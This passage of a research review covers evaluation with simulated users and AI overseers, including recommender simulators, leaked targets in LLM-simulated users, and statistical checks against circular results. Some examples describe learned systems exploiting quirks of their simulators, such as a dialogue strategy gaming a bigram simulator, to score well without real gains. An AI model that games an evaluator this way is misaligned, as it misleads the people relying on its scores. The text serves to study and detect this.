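One agent trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. Both were then tested in eight environments with nine other simulators and no human users. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 to the other agent's 26.1. Adding coaching notes based on the simulator's private thoughts raised the MIMESIS-trained agent's average to 31.1.

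The result shows that the agent hadn't merely adapted to MIMESIS. It also agrees with the human study by Suh and colleagues, in which a simulator based on real messages worked better for training than a role-player. But in that study, a 12-point gain with an unfamiliar simulator disappeared with people, so a 3-point advantage across nine simulators isn't enough to predict that people would notice a difference. The nine simulators, like a panel of related judges, also probably amount to fewer than nine independent tests.

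Giving the simulator more tasks can make circularity harder to detect. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators trained to write the user's messages and rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. These ratings can replace a separate judge during training, which cuts the computation needed by more than half. But if the simulator has an unrealistic preference, it can both steer the conversation towards that preference and reward the assistant for satisfying it.

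The main test of the simulators' feedback is itself circular. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the reference ratings by reading real conversations, and it also decided which simulated replies counted as criticism. It was also one of the simulators being compared, and it came first on both measures of feedback. That ranking may be right, since Gemini was probably the most capable model in the comparison, but a test against ratings from the users themselves would be fairer.

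## Simulated users in recommender research

A recommender system chooses which films, products or songs to show each person. Its developers usually have plenty of data, because every click, rating and purchase goes into a log. But the log only records people's reactions to things they came across. If a new recommender would have shown someone a different film, developers usually can't tell from the log whether that person would have liked it.

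A live test compares a new recommender with the old one by giving each to different users. However, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) warns that bad recommendations make users less satisfied and more likely to leave. This especially affects reinforcement learning, which has to try many poor recommendations before it finds good ones. Many researchers also have no platform with live users, as Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*. They therefore test recommenders on simulated users, built either by fitting a statistical model to logged user behavior or by asking a language model to play the user.

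### Filling in the missing ratings

A log of ratings is a large table with a row for each person, a column for each item, and mostly empty cells. *Matrix factorisation* fills the empty cells by assuming that a few hidden traits explain everyone's tastes. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the predicted rating of item i by user u is

ŷ_ui = p_u · q_i + a_u + b_i + c.

p_u lists how much the user cares about each trait, and q_i lists how much of each trait the item has. The other terms account for generous raters, well-liked items and the overall average. A table with only a few hidden traits is called *low-rank*, and Huang and colleagues tried between 5 and 40 traits.

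A choice rule then determines the user's behaviour from the completed table. In their simulator, the recommender suggests ten items in a row, and the user clicks on any item rated above 3 out of 5 and skips the rest.

Matrix factorisation is also a standard way to build the recommender. Testing this kind of recommender on users simulated with matrix factorisation is an inverse crime, because the simulated tastes have exactly the structure that the recommender assumes. Suppose ratings run from −2 to 2 and depend on one hidden trait, and we ignore the other terms. Ann and Bo have rated three films, while Cy and Dee have rated only one.

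| | Space film | War film | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, logged | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Bo, logged | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cy, logged | 2 | ? | ? |
| Dee, logged | −2 | ? | ? |
| Cy, filled in by the simulator | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Dee, filled in by the simulator | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cy, real tastes | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Dee, real tastes | −2 | −1 | 1 |

A single trait fits the log perfectly if its values are 2, 1 and −1 for the films, 1 for Ann and Cy, and −1 for Bo and Dee. A low-rank recommender learns the same values, so it recommends the war film to Cy and the musical to Dee. A rival recommender detects that Cy and Dee both praise the musical's star in their reviews, so it recommends the musical to both.

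| Recommender | Films liked by simulated users | Films liked by real users |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Rival | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The low-rank recommender wins in the simulation only because the simulator removed the part of Cy's taste that a single trait can't express. The effect should be milder with real data, since a few traits do explain a good deal of what people like. But this kind of simulator will always understate the performance of a method whose strength is finding the preferences those traits don't explain.

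Huang and colleagues' learner was a neural network that learns by trial and error, so its form was less like the simulator's than in this example. They also compared two simulators that both used matrix factorisation, so the low-rank assumption shouldn't favour either. That assumption would be a more serious problem in a comparison between different kinds of recommender.

### How selection in the logs reaches the simulator

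The filled-in ratings can also be wrong because the logged ratings are unrepresentative. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) describes two causes: users chose what to rate, and the recommender in use at the time determined what they were shown.

Ratings can depend heavily on whether users choose which items they rate. Huang and colleagues used Yahoo!R3, a public dataset in which some users also rated items picked at random. The top rating of 5 made up 24.6% of ratings for items users chose themselves, but only 2.6% for the random items. People evidently rate what they expect to like, so a simulator fitted to ratings of self-chosen items will rate items too highly.

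Suppose half of all users would give a film 5 and the other half would give it 1, for a true average of 3. If the first group has a 40% chance of rating the film and the second a 10% chance, the expected average in the log is

(0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 4.2.

The usual correction, which Huang and colleagues took from "Recommendations as Treatments", divides each rating's weight by the probability that it would appear in the log. Each 5 then gets a weight of 1/0.4 and each 1 a weight of 1/0.1, which brings the average back to 3. In practice researchers have to estimate these probabilities, and the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

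Huang and colleagues tested whether the bias affects recommenders by training one in an ordinary simulator and another in a simulator corrected for the bias. Throughout training, the first recommender got more clicks from its simulated users than the second got from its own. They then tested both in a third simulator, based on ratings of random items, and the second recommender did better in most comparisons. Choosing between the two by their training scores would therefore usually have meant picking the worse recommender.

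The third simulator also has a weakness, because random ratings cover only a few items per person. One version let the recommenders suggest only items that the person had actually rated. In this version, the two recommenders did not differ significantly on Yahoo!R3, though the corrected one did better on a much smaller dataset of 290 people rating coats. The other version used another rating model to predict the missing ratings, and the corrected recommender did better on both datasets. The clearest evidence for the corrected recommender on Yahoo!R3 therefore depends on predicted ratings.

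The corrected simulator can also produce worse recommenders than the ordinary one, as it did over ten suggestions in artificial data with little selection. Huang and colleagues suspect that it gave too much weight to low ratings.

Their artificial data also show why a simulator's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Only 8.8% of the true ratings were above 3, so a simulated user who skipped everything would have been right 91.2% of the time. That is more accurate than both the corrected simulator (90.1%) and the ordinary one (85.6%), but a recommender could learn nothing from a user who always skips.

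Selection bias is still a problem for evaluation. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) used the same coat ratings and found a large gap between scores based on the biased data and scores based on a randomised benchmark. *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure* (2023) fits one simulator to 70% of the records of what users saw and a second, for evaluation, to the other 30%. This keeps the two simulators from fitting the noise in the same records, but it doesn't remove selection bias, because both still learn from what the same earlier recommender showed.

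### RecSim and Virtual Taobao

RecSim, a well-known simulator that Ie and colleagues released in 2019, has three main parts: a model of the users, a model of the items, and a rule for how users choose. Researchers can set these parts directly, so the assumptions are easy to see and change, but real users may not behave as assumed.

Virtual Taobao learned its users from the records of hundreds of millions of customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, describe how they built it and used it to improve product search:

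1. One network learned to invent customers and their search requests, while a second tried to tell them from real ones. The standard version of this method produced mostly the commonest types of customer, so Shi and colleagues added terms that reward variety and a realistic mix.
2. A simulated customer learned to respond to each page of results by buying, turning the page or leaving. It learned alongside an imitation of Taobao's own search engine, so that it could respond to more than one search strategy.
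3. A new search strategy learned by reinforcement learning to make the simulated customers buy.

The new strategy then served real customers, and it earned over 2% more revenue than a strategy built with ordinary supervised learning. The revenue came from real purchases, so the simulator's errors couldn't inflate it. This is good evidence that a fitted simulator can be realistic enough to train on, but weaker evidence that the simulator could rank many competing strategies correctly, especially ones very different from those in its records.

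Shi and colleagues noticed the same limit. Virtual Taobao behaved most like the real site when the new strategy resembled the old one, but a similar strategy offers little improvement. A powerful learning algorithm could also do well with the simulated customers and badly with real ones, so the researchers limited the size of the actions the strategy could take. The logs only record how people reacted to what the old system selected, so the simulator's predictions about anything new are guesses, and this favours strategies that imitate the old system.

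*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises two other simplifications in Virtual Taobao. The search engine produces a list of 27 numbers instead of choosing specific products, and its choices don't affect what the user does in the next round.

### Simulated users who know the answer

Language models made it possible to test *conversational recommenders*, which ask what someone wants and suggest items as they chat, in a new way. Older tests used fixed conversations between people. The system read a conversation up to some point and got credit if its next suggestions included the target, the film the human recommender had suggested.

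*Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with iEvaLM, a method in which a language model plays a user who wants the target film and the recommender has up to five turns to find it. The score is *recall@k*, the share of conversations in which the target is among the recommender's top k suggestions.

Some systems' scores rose a great deal. According to the project's code page, RUCAIBox's *iEvaLM-CRS*, ChatGPT's recall@10 on ReDial, a set of conversations about films, rose from 0.174 with fixed conversations to 0.440 in free chat, and to 0.536 when it asked about the film's attributes. UniCRS, a specially built recommendation system, rose from 0.215 to 0.317 in free chat. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, OpenDialKG, where asking about attributes lowered the recall@10 of all three specialised systems.

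Wang and colleagues concluded that the old tests underestimated ChatGPT. They may be right, since a system can't ask questions in a fixed conversation. But a system with five turns also has more chances to name the film, even if it learns nothing from the user's answers.

Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found a more serious problem. The simulated user had the target film's title and sometimes revealed it, so the recommender only had to repeat it. The human conversations preceding the simulated turns sometimes named the film too. They reran the test, then excluded the successful conversations in which either leak had occurred. They also built a repaired simulator that had the film's attributes but received its title only after a correct recommendation. The table shows recall@10 on ReDial.

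| System | iEvaLM, as designed | iEvaLM, leaks removed | Repaired simulator, leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.539 | 0.271 | 0.458 |
| UniCRS | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| KBRD | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| BARCOR | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.195 |

Removing the leaks halved ChatGPT's score but hardly changed BARCOR's, and BARCOR moved ahead of KBRD. The leaks affected the ranking as well as the scores, evidently because the systems differed in how well they used a leaked title.

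The middle column probably overcorrects, because it leaves out successes that followed a leak, and some of those systems might have found the film anyway. The repaired simulator avoids much of this problem because its users rarely reveal the title, and ChatGPT kept most of its original score with it. So Wang and colleagues were probably right that ChatGPT was better than the old test suggested, but wrong about how much of the improvement came from conversation.

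The systems' ranking also depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues write that ChatGPT remained the best system without the leaks, which is true for recall@10 and recall@50. But on OpenDialKG, ChatGPT's recall@1 fell from 0.425 to 0.127, while BARCOR's fell only from 0.273 to 0.198, making BARCOR the best of the four at putting the right film first.

In most of the successful conversations, the system found the film on its first turn, before the simulated user had said anything. The test therefore mostly measured how well the systems used the earlier human conversation.

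As with a reward oracle, the target both shapes the feedback and determines the score, so the leak can inflate results even if the recommender and the simulated user share no errors. In *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!*, Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that a simulated user who knows the target turns the test into a guessing game, and they propose simulated users without a target. Such users would also be more realistic, since people who ask for a recommendation often don't have a particular film in mind.

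*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists leakage among three critical problems, this time because simulators repeat titles from the user's history word for word. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) warns that a recommender built on a language model may have memorized the test data. If the same language model also simulates the user, both could have memorized the same ratings, and the simulated user's approval would then be poor evidence that the recommender had inferred anyone's preferences.

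### How simulated film fans differ from real ones

Removing the leaks doesn't make simulated users realistic. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with people on five tasks: choosing films to talk about, saying whether they liked a film, giving an opinion of it, asking for a recommendation and responding to one.

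The simulated users talked about far fewer films than real users did. Yoon and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which was 11.73 for people on the discussion site Reddit and 4.78 for GPT-4 when it was given only a made-up name (a title and surname). If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, people's choices were as varied as random picks from about 3,400 equally likely films, while GPT-4's were as varied as picks from about 27. Telling GPT-4 which film a real user had mentioned, and when, raised its equivalent number to about 720.

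The simulated users mostly mentioned popular films. Logs also contain many more ratings of popular films, so a recommender trained on them may favor those films too. Such a recommender would look better when tested with these simulated users than with people, which would be a clear case of circularity. Yoon and colleagues didn't test any recommenders, so we don't know how large the effect would be.

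Simulated users were also too positive. When asked whether they had liked well-known films, those generated by one model always answered yes, and GPT-4's answers had a correlation of only 0.24 with real ratings. Some unrealistic behaviour is easy to fix, though. When Yoon and colleagues told each simulated user to be not picky, moderately picky or extremely picky about films, GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.75.

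The simulated users' requests were harder to improve. People asked for "Movies about alcoholism" or "Rock climbing movies", while the models wrote "Movie recs?" or asked for something "gripping". GPT-4's requests were 23% less varied than people's, and none of the other prompts that Yoon and colleagues tried made a significant difference. Handling unusual requests well would do little to raise a recommender's score in tests with such users.

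These models are old, but simulated users still seem to approve too much. "Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems" says that simulated users accept most film suggestions whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half.

### Customers who don't buy

Most comparisons of simulated users with people, including the one in which simulated customers cooperated too much, rely on participants who play an assigned role. Someone told to return an air purifier can't decide that returning it isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used real decisions from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents seeking partners for their adult children through a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these parents, 793 paid.

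Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points and asked a language model to write the customer's next message. Another language model then assigned each real and simulated message a stage from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Both messages followed the same conversation, so any difference in stage had to come from the customer or from the model that assigned the stages.

When a Claude model played the customer, its messages were 0.09 stages too keen for people who later paid and 0.40 stages too keen for people who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5%. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?". The share of non-buyers' messages that seemed to be considering a purchase was 21.9% in the real conversations and 40.1% in the simulated ones, but the share that were deciding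 to buy was 4.3% in both.

The match for buyers that Chen describes as almost exact holds only on average. Real buyers were considering a purchase in 33.7% of their messages and simulated buyers in 46.6%, so the simulator overstated interest in buying for both groups.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers, leaving the gap between the groups almost unchanged. Chen concludes that the simulator could now act uninterested but still couldn't identify which users should be uninterested.

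That conclusion may be too harsh, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap. Suppose that after a certain conversation, half of customers show interest (stage 3) and half resist (stage 0). Eventually, 60% of the interested customers and 20% of the others buy. A perfect simulator has no information about who will buy, so it also simulates interest half the time, for an average stage of 1.5.

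| Customers | Real average stage | Perfect simulator | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later bought | 2.25 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Didn't buy | 1.00 | 1.5 | +0.50 |

The apparent bias comes from sorting the customers by something that happened later. The instructed simulator's results show the same pattern, with too much interest for non-buyers and too little for buyers. Chen's samples also contained about as many buyers as non-buyers, whereas only 28% of all the customers bought. If the two groups were weighted by their real shares, the instructed simulator's average bias would be about +0.02 stages, compared with +0.31 for the original. The instruction may therefore have removed most of the bias in average interest, though the simulator could still be wrong about particular customers.

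Chen also grouped messages by what the sales agent had just done instead of by what the customer did later, so hindsight can't explain this result. The table shows how often customers seemed to be considering a purchase.

| Agent's previous move | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
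| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |

The simulator was nearly right after a neutral question and 30 points too high after a pitch. A test with simulated customers would therefore favour a pushy agent over one that asks questions, and training with them would reward pitching more than real customers do. Chen ran this comparison only with the original simulator, so we don't know whether allowing the simulator to lose interest would also correct this error.

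The gaps between buyers and non-buyers stayed similar when a DeepSeek model played the customer or assigned the stages instead. The main limits are that no people checked the stage labels and each simulated customer wrote only one message at a time. The setting is also unusual, since Chinese parents may refuse a matchmaker more indirectly than other customers would refuse a salesperson.

### The case for simulation

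Errors that help every recommender equally don't change the ranking. Zerhoudi found a similar effect in simulated surveys, where 65% of the error that the simulators shared was the same in every country and so cancelled when two countries were compared. The rest didn't cancel, so the average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points. Errors from leaked titles and sales pitches wouldn't cancel either, because they favour some recommenders over others.

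Giving simulators better information about users can also help. *SimulatorArena* compared simulated users with people in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a user's background and writing style agreed closely with human judgements of the assistants. The study covered assistants rather than recommenders, but its result fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that giving a simulator a real user's history makes its choices more varied.

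Perhaps the best argument for simulation is that some questions take too long to answer with a live test. Suppose recommender A shows sensational videos and gets 0.6 clicks per user each month, but 10% of its users leave every month. Recommender B gets 0.5 clicks and loses 5%. A one-month test would favour A by 20%. For each user at the start, the total number of clicks after n months is

A: 6(1 − 0.9^n)  B: 10(1 − 0.95^n).

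B moves ahead in the ninth month, and in the long run it gets 10 clicks to A's 6. A live test would need most of a year to show this, and by then the company would probably have changed both recommenders.

Some simulators can't show whether a search strategy gradually drives people away. In Virtual Taobao, for example, new customers always come from the same distribution, however badly the site served earlier ones. With a platform like RecSim, a researcher can write a rule for how users lose interest and see what follows from it.

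The answer then depends on the rule, and a recommender designed around the same rule will look better than it is. But the simulation can still show which assumption matters most. In this example, A and B get the same number of clicks in the long run if A loses 6% of its users each month, and A gets more if it loses fewer. A live test could estimate A's actual loss rate from a few months of data, without waiting for B to catch up.

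## Checks that can expose circular results

A team can learn a good deal about whether its result is circular without repeating the whole experiment with people. Some checks need only more simulation. They can show that a result depends on which simulated overseer was used, but they can't reveal an error that all the simulated overseers share. To find such an error, researchers need a *human anchor*, a small set of real human judgements used to check or correct the simulated ones.

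### Cross-testing

A learner that has merely adapted to its own simulator should do worse with other simulators. To test for this:

1. Build several simulators that work in different ways, not just with different prompts.
2. Train one learner with each simulator.
3. Test every learner on every simulator and put the scores in a grid.
4. Compare each learner's score on its own simulator with its scores on the others.

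The check comes from a 2005 paper on spoken dialogue by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They fitted three simulated users to 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems. The simplest, called Bigram, chose its reply based only on the system's last action. A booking strategy earned up to 200 points for obtaining and confirming four flight details, and lost one point for each action it took.

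The strategy trained with Bigram scored 129.9 on Bigram, compared with 108.2 for the best handwritten system in the recordings. On a more sophisticated simulator it scored only 62.9. The strategy had learned to repeat a detail back to the user without asking anything, then wait. Bigram often replied to this because people in its training data had replied to turns that contained such remarks, but the better simulators usually stayed silent. Testing on Bigram alone would have hidden the problem, because all three learned strategies did about equally well there.

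The grid did not reveal a fault that all three simulators shared. Every learned strategy began by asking for all four details at once, and all three simulators handled this without difficulty. Real callers would probably have been misheard more often or have hung up. Schatzmann and colleagues noticed the pattern only by reading the strategies.

They also checked the strategies against the recordings by measuring whether conversations that resembled a learned strategy had gone better. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 for the best strategy and 0.16 for Bigram's, but they ranked the three strategies in a plausible order. This check uses real people's behaviour and takes almost no extra work. However, it can't assess actions that no recorded system took, such as asking for everything at once.

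Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), who are not the Virtual Taobao team, added the human test that the earlier study lacked in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*. They built six simulated restaurant customers. Three chose what to say using handwritten rules, and three had learned to do so from recorded conversations. The researchers trained one system with each customer, tested each system with all six customers, for 36 combinations, and had 100 online workers try each system. The last column counts a partly solved problem as half.

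| Simulator used in training | Success on that simulator | Average over all six | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Rules, template sentences | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Learned, template sentences | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
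| Learned, all in one network | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The system that people rated best came fifth of six on its own simulator but first on the grid average. Across all six systems, the rank correlation with people's ratings is 0.14 for the own-simulator scores and 0.83 for the grid averages. Leaving out each system's own simulator doesn't change the order of the grid averages. Six systems are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but the difference between them is large.

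But the grid average is a poor estimate of absolute success. It gives the third system in the table 57.3%, while people reported 82.3%. It also depends on which simulators are in the grid. If Shi and colleagues had used only the three learned simulators, the system in the fifth row would have had the highest average, at 93.5%. The learned simulators rarely asked whether anything else was available, so they didn't penalise systems that handled this question badly. It is therefore better to choose simulators with different weaknesses and publish the whole grid, not only its average.

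Variety among simulators is harder to get with language models. In the writing-assistant experiment by Suh and colleagues, more than half of one assistant's simulated gain remained after the simulator was changed, but people saw none of it. Phan and colleagues propose judging simulators both by how closely they resemble people and by how well agents trained with them perform elsewhere. That seems right, as long as those agents are eventually tested with people.

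### Measuring the effect of relatedness

A drop in score on an unfamiliar simulator doesn't show that the original simulator favoured a relative, since the new one may simply be stricter. Researchers can separate these explanations by having an overseer from each of several model families score a learner from each family. With two families, this gives only the average advantage of being related. With three or more, it gives a separate figure for each family. Take these invented scores:

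| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 56 | 55 | 45 |
| Learner B | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Learner C | 60 | 65 | 58 |

Judge A scores learner A, from its own family, below learner C, so any favouritism isn't visible from its scores alone. Judge B gives learner A 55. Judge A is 5 points stricter than judge B, based on their scores for learner C, so without a family advantage it would be expected to give learner A 50. It gives 56, so family A's advantage is 6 points. The same calculation gives 0 for family B and 3 for family C. With real data, researchers would use several learners from each family and a regression, because any single score is noisy.

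This calculation assumes that, apart from the family advantage, a judge is equally strict with everyone. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this kind of grid for pairwise comparisons, in which one system's win is another's loss. It finds that differences in quality distort each family's estimate in a specific way, and corrects this without a true score for every answer. It also records how predictable each answer is to the judge. If the family advantage shrinks once the analysis accounts for predictability, familiar wording probably explains part of the advantage.

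Human ratings strengthen the analysis. *Play Favorites* (2025) predicts a judge's score from five things: the judge's general strictness, the human rating of the same answer, the quality being rated, whether the judge wrote the answer, and whether a model from its family did. Suppose people give the judge's own answers an average of 3.5 out of 5 and other models' answers 4.0, while the judge gives both 4.0. If the judge otherwise follows human ratings point for point, it is favouring itself by half a point, even though its two averages are equal.

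If judges from every family share a preference, such as one for text that sounds like a language model, neither design detects it. Adding human-written answers to the regression would help reveal it. Choosing overseers whose errors rarely match the learner's also helps.

### Placebo overseers

A *placebo overseer* has the same form as the learner but contains no information about human preferences. If a method does as well with the placebo as with the simulated overseer, its success may show only that it can learn preferences of that form.

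For a reward-model experiment, researchers could make one like this:

1. Take the pretrained network that the learner's reward model starts from.
2. Freeze it and attach a final layer with random weights, so that it gives every answer a consistent but arbitrary score.
3. Use these scores to label the training data and to evaluate the result, exactly as in the main experiment.
4. Repeat with several random layers, and compare the methods' scores and ranking with those from the main experiment.

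In robot control, a randomly chosen reward function can do the same job, with the usual summed-reward rule turning it into choices.

Suppose method A beats method B by 90 to 80 with the simulated overseer and by 88 to 78 with placebos. A is better at recovering preferences of this kind, but its 10-point lead is little evidence that it learns more about people. If the methods tied with the placebos, A's lead with the simulated overseer would have to depend on what that overseer prefers. Those preferences could resemble people's or reflect an error the overseer shares with A, and the placebo test can't distinguish between the two.

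Purely random feedback is a weaker control than a placebo because it gives the learner no consistent pattern to find. The random teacher in the study of teacher-aware learning and the random markings in the study of picture questions could show whether the content of the feedback mattered. A placebo also tests whether any consistent feedback of the right form would have produced the same result.

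A placebo has to share the error researchers are worried about. In the model p = u + c + e, a judge that scored only c would give the chosen output an expected score of 1 point, which equals the inflation. But a random final layer won't usually reproduce a specific error such as a preference for confident prose. Placebos are therefore better at exposing shared mathematical form than shared preferences, and subtracting a placebo's score from the main result wouldn't normally correct it.

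### Disagreement among simulators

Checking whether several simulators agree requires no human data, but simulators can agree and still be wrong. Zerhoudi tested whether agreement indicates accuracy by having six language models from four families answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, then comparing their answers with real surveys. As with related judges, an error that all the simulators share shifts their estimates in the same direction, so the spread between the estimates doesn't reveal it. If 40% of people choose an option, three simulators that estimate 58%, 60% and 62% are about 20 points too high despite agreeing closely. Estimates of 30%, 40% and 50% are much further apart, but their average is correct.

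Shared error made up 58% of the error variance, but disagreement was still informative about the rest. Zerhoudi counted an average estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points off. For single countries, disagreement was greater for an invalid estimate than for a valid one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For differences between two countries, this rose to 87%, largely because much of the shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

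This makes disagreement useful for deciding what people should check first. Sending the most disputed 20% of country comparisons to people lowered the share of invalid results among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only comparisons with enough data to decide. Of all the comparisons left to the simulators, including those without enough data, about a quarter were clearly wrong, about a quarter acceptable, and the rest undecided.

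Zerhoudi then used human data to estimate the shared error directly. For each question and answer option, Zerhoudi averaged the simulators' errors in seven countries and subtracted that average from their estimates for the other five. The average error fell by about a third, from 0.194 to 0.129. As a control, Zerhoudi shuffled the corrections among questions, and the error rose to 0.246. The improvement therefore came from information about each particular question rather than from a general shift in the estimates. The correction did not change how much the simulators disagreed, because it moved all their estimates for a given question and answer option by the same amount.

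The correction worked best on questions where the error was similar in every country. It reduced the error by 0.123 for the third of questions whose error varied least between countries, but by only 0.019 for the third whose error varied most.

A similar correction might work for learners. Researchers could estimate a simulator's bias on older systems that people have already judged, then subtract it from a new system's score. But this assumes that the bias is the same for the new system, and optimising against the simulator would probably increase it. For example, re-ranking search results with Umbrela's labels more than doubled the share of system pairs whose order differed between those labels and human labels. Zerhoudi's surveys involved no optimisation, so they can't show how well a correction would work after it.

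### Correcting a score with human labels

The safest correction uses human judgements of the system being evaluated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to combine a small human sample with a large simulated one. The resulting confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the simulator is. For a win rate, the procedure is:

1. Have the simulated overseer judge a large set of items.
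2. Have both people and the overseer judge a smaller random sample of the same kind of items.
3. On the smaller sample, subtract the simulated win rate from the human one.
4. Add this difference to the simulated win rate on the large set.

Suppose the simulated win rate is 62% on 5,000 items. On another 200 items, the simulated win rate is also 62%, but the human win rate is 54%, and the overseer and the people agree on 66% of the items. The correction is the human rate minus the simulated rate, or −8 points, so the corrected win rate for the 5,000 items is 54%.

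This estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the simulator. The difference between the human and simulated judgements is +1 or −1 on the 34% of items where they disagree, and 0 on the others. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.34 − 0.08² = 0.334, while the variance of the human judgements is only 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. Dividing 0.334 by 200, adding the small uncertainty from the 5,000 simulated items and taking the square root gives the corrected estimate a standard error of 0.041, compared with 0.035 for the 200 human labels.

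Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulator less weight. If h is the human win rate on the small sample, s₁ the simulated win rate on the same items and s₂ the simulated win rate on the large set, the estimate is

h − λ(s₁ − s₂).

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The term in brackets adjusts for luck in the small sample. If the simulated win rate were 65% on the small sample and 62% on the large one, the small sample would probably contain items that favour the system, and the estimate would move down. The best λ for a win rate is

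λ = Cov(human, simulated) / [Var(simulated) × (1 + n/N)],

where n is the number of items that people judged and N is the number that only the simulator judged. Here the covariance is 0.075 and the simulated variance is 0.236, so λ is about 0.31.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 simulated judgements | 62% | 0.007 |
| 200 human judgements | 54% | 0.035 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 54% | 0.041 |
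| Both, with λ = 0.31 | 54% | 0.034 |

With the best weight, the 200 human labels are worth about 220. Unlimited simulated judgements would raise this only to 221, because the gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual human judgements. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n human labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²).

Here the correlation ρ is 0.31. Doubling the value of the human labels would require a correlation of 0.71, or about 85% agreement with people if wins and losses are equally common. In *AlpacaFarm*, one person matched the majority of other people only 66% of the time, so even an excellent simulator may not be able to reach 85% when tastes vary.

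Published gains are similarly small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Another study used 100 human responses to each of two surveys and gained up to 14%.

The human anchor is more useful for exposing a false result than for saving labels. The simulated judgements alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 63%, which suggests a clear win. The weighted estimate gives an interval of 47% to 61%, so the system may not beat its reference. The 8-point correction is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 0 to 16 points.

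Because people judge the learner's own outputs, the correction accounts for any inflation from circularity. It applies only to that learner, so researchers who compare methods need human judgements of each method's final outputs, and often many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two methods with win rates near 54%, they would need about 1,560 human judgements of each, or about 1,400 with help from this simulator. The 200 items also have to be a random sample that nobody uses to train or adjust the simulator. The correction cannot fix the human raters' own mistakes.

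### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Prediction-powered inference corrects a score but doesn't decide whether a simulated annotator is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for that decision:

1. Have at least three people, and the model, label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model or this person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
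3. Test whether the model does as well as this person, allowing it to fall short by a margin ε because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose a model does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 78%. The 8-point shortfall is within the 0.2 margin, so the model could pass with enough items.

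On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. This task is the most similar to what an LLM judge does in preference research, but the models are now old and the dataset had only 120 items.

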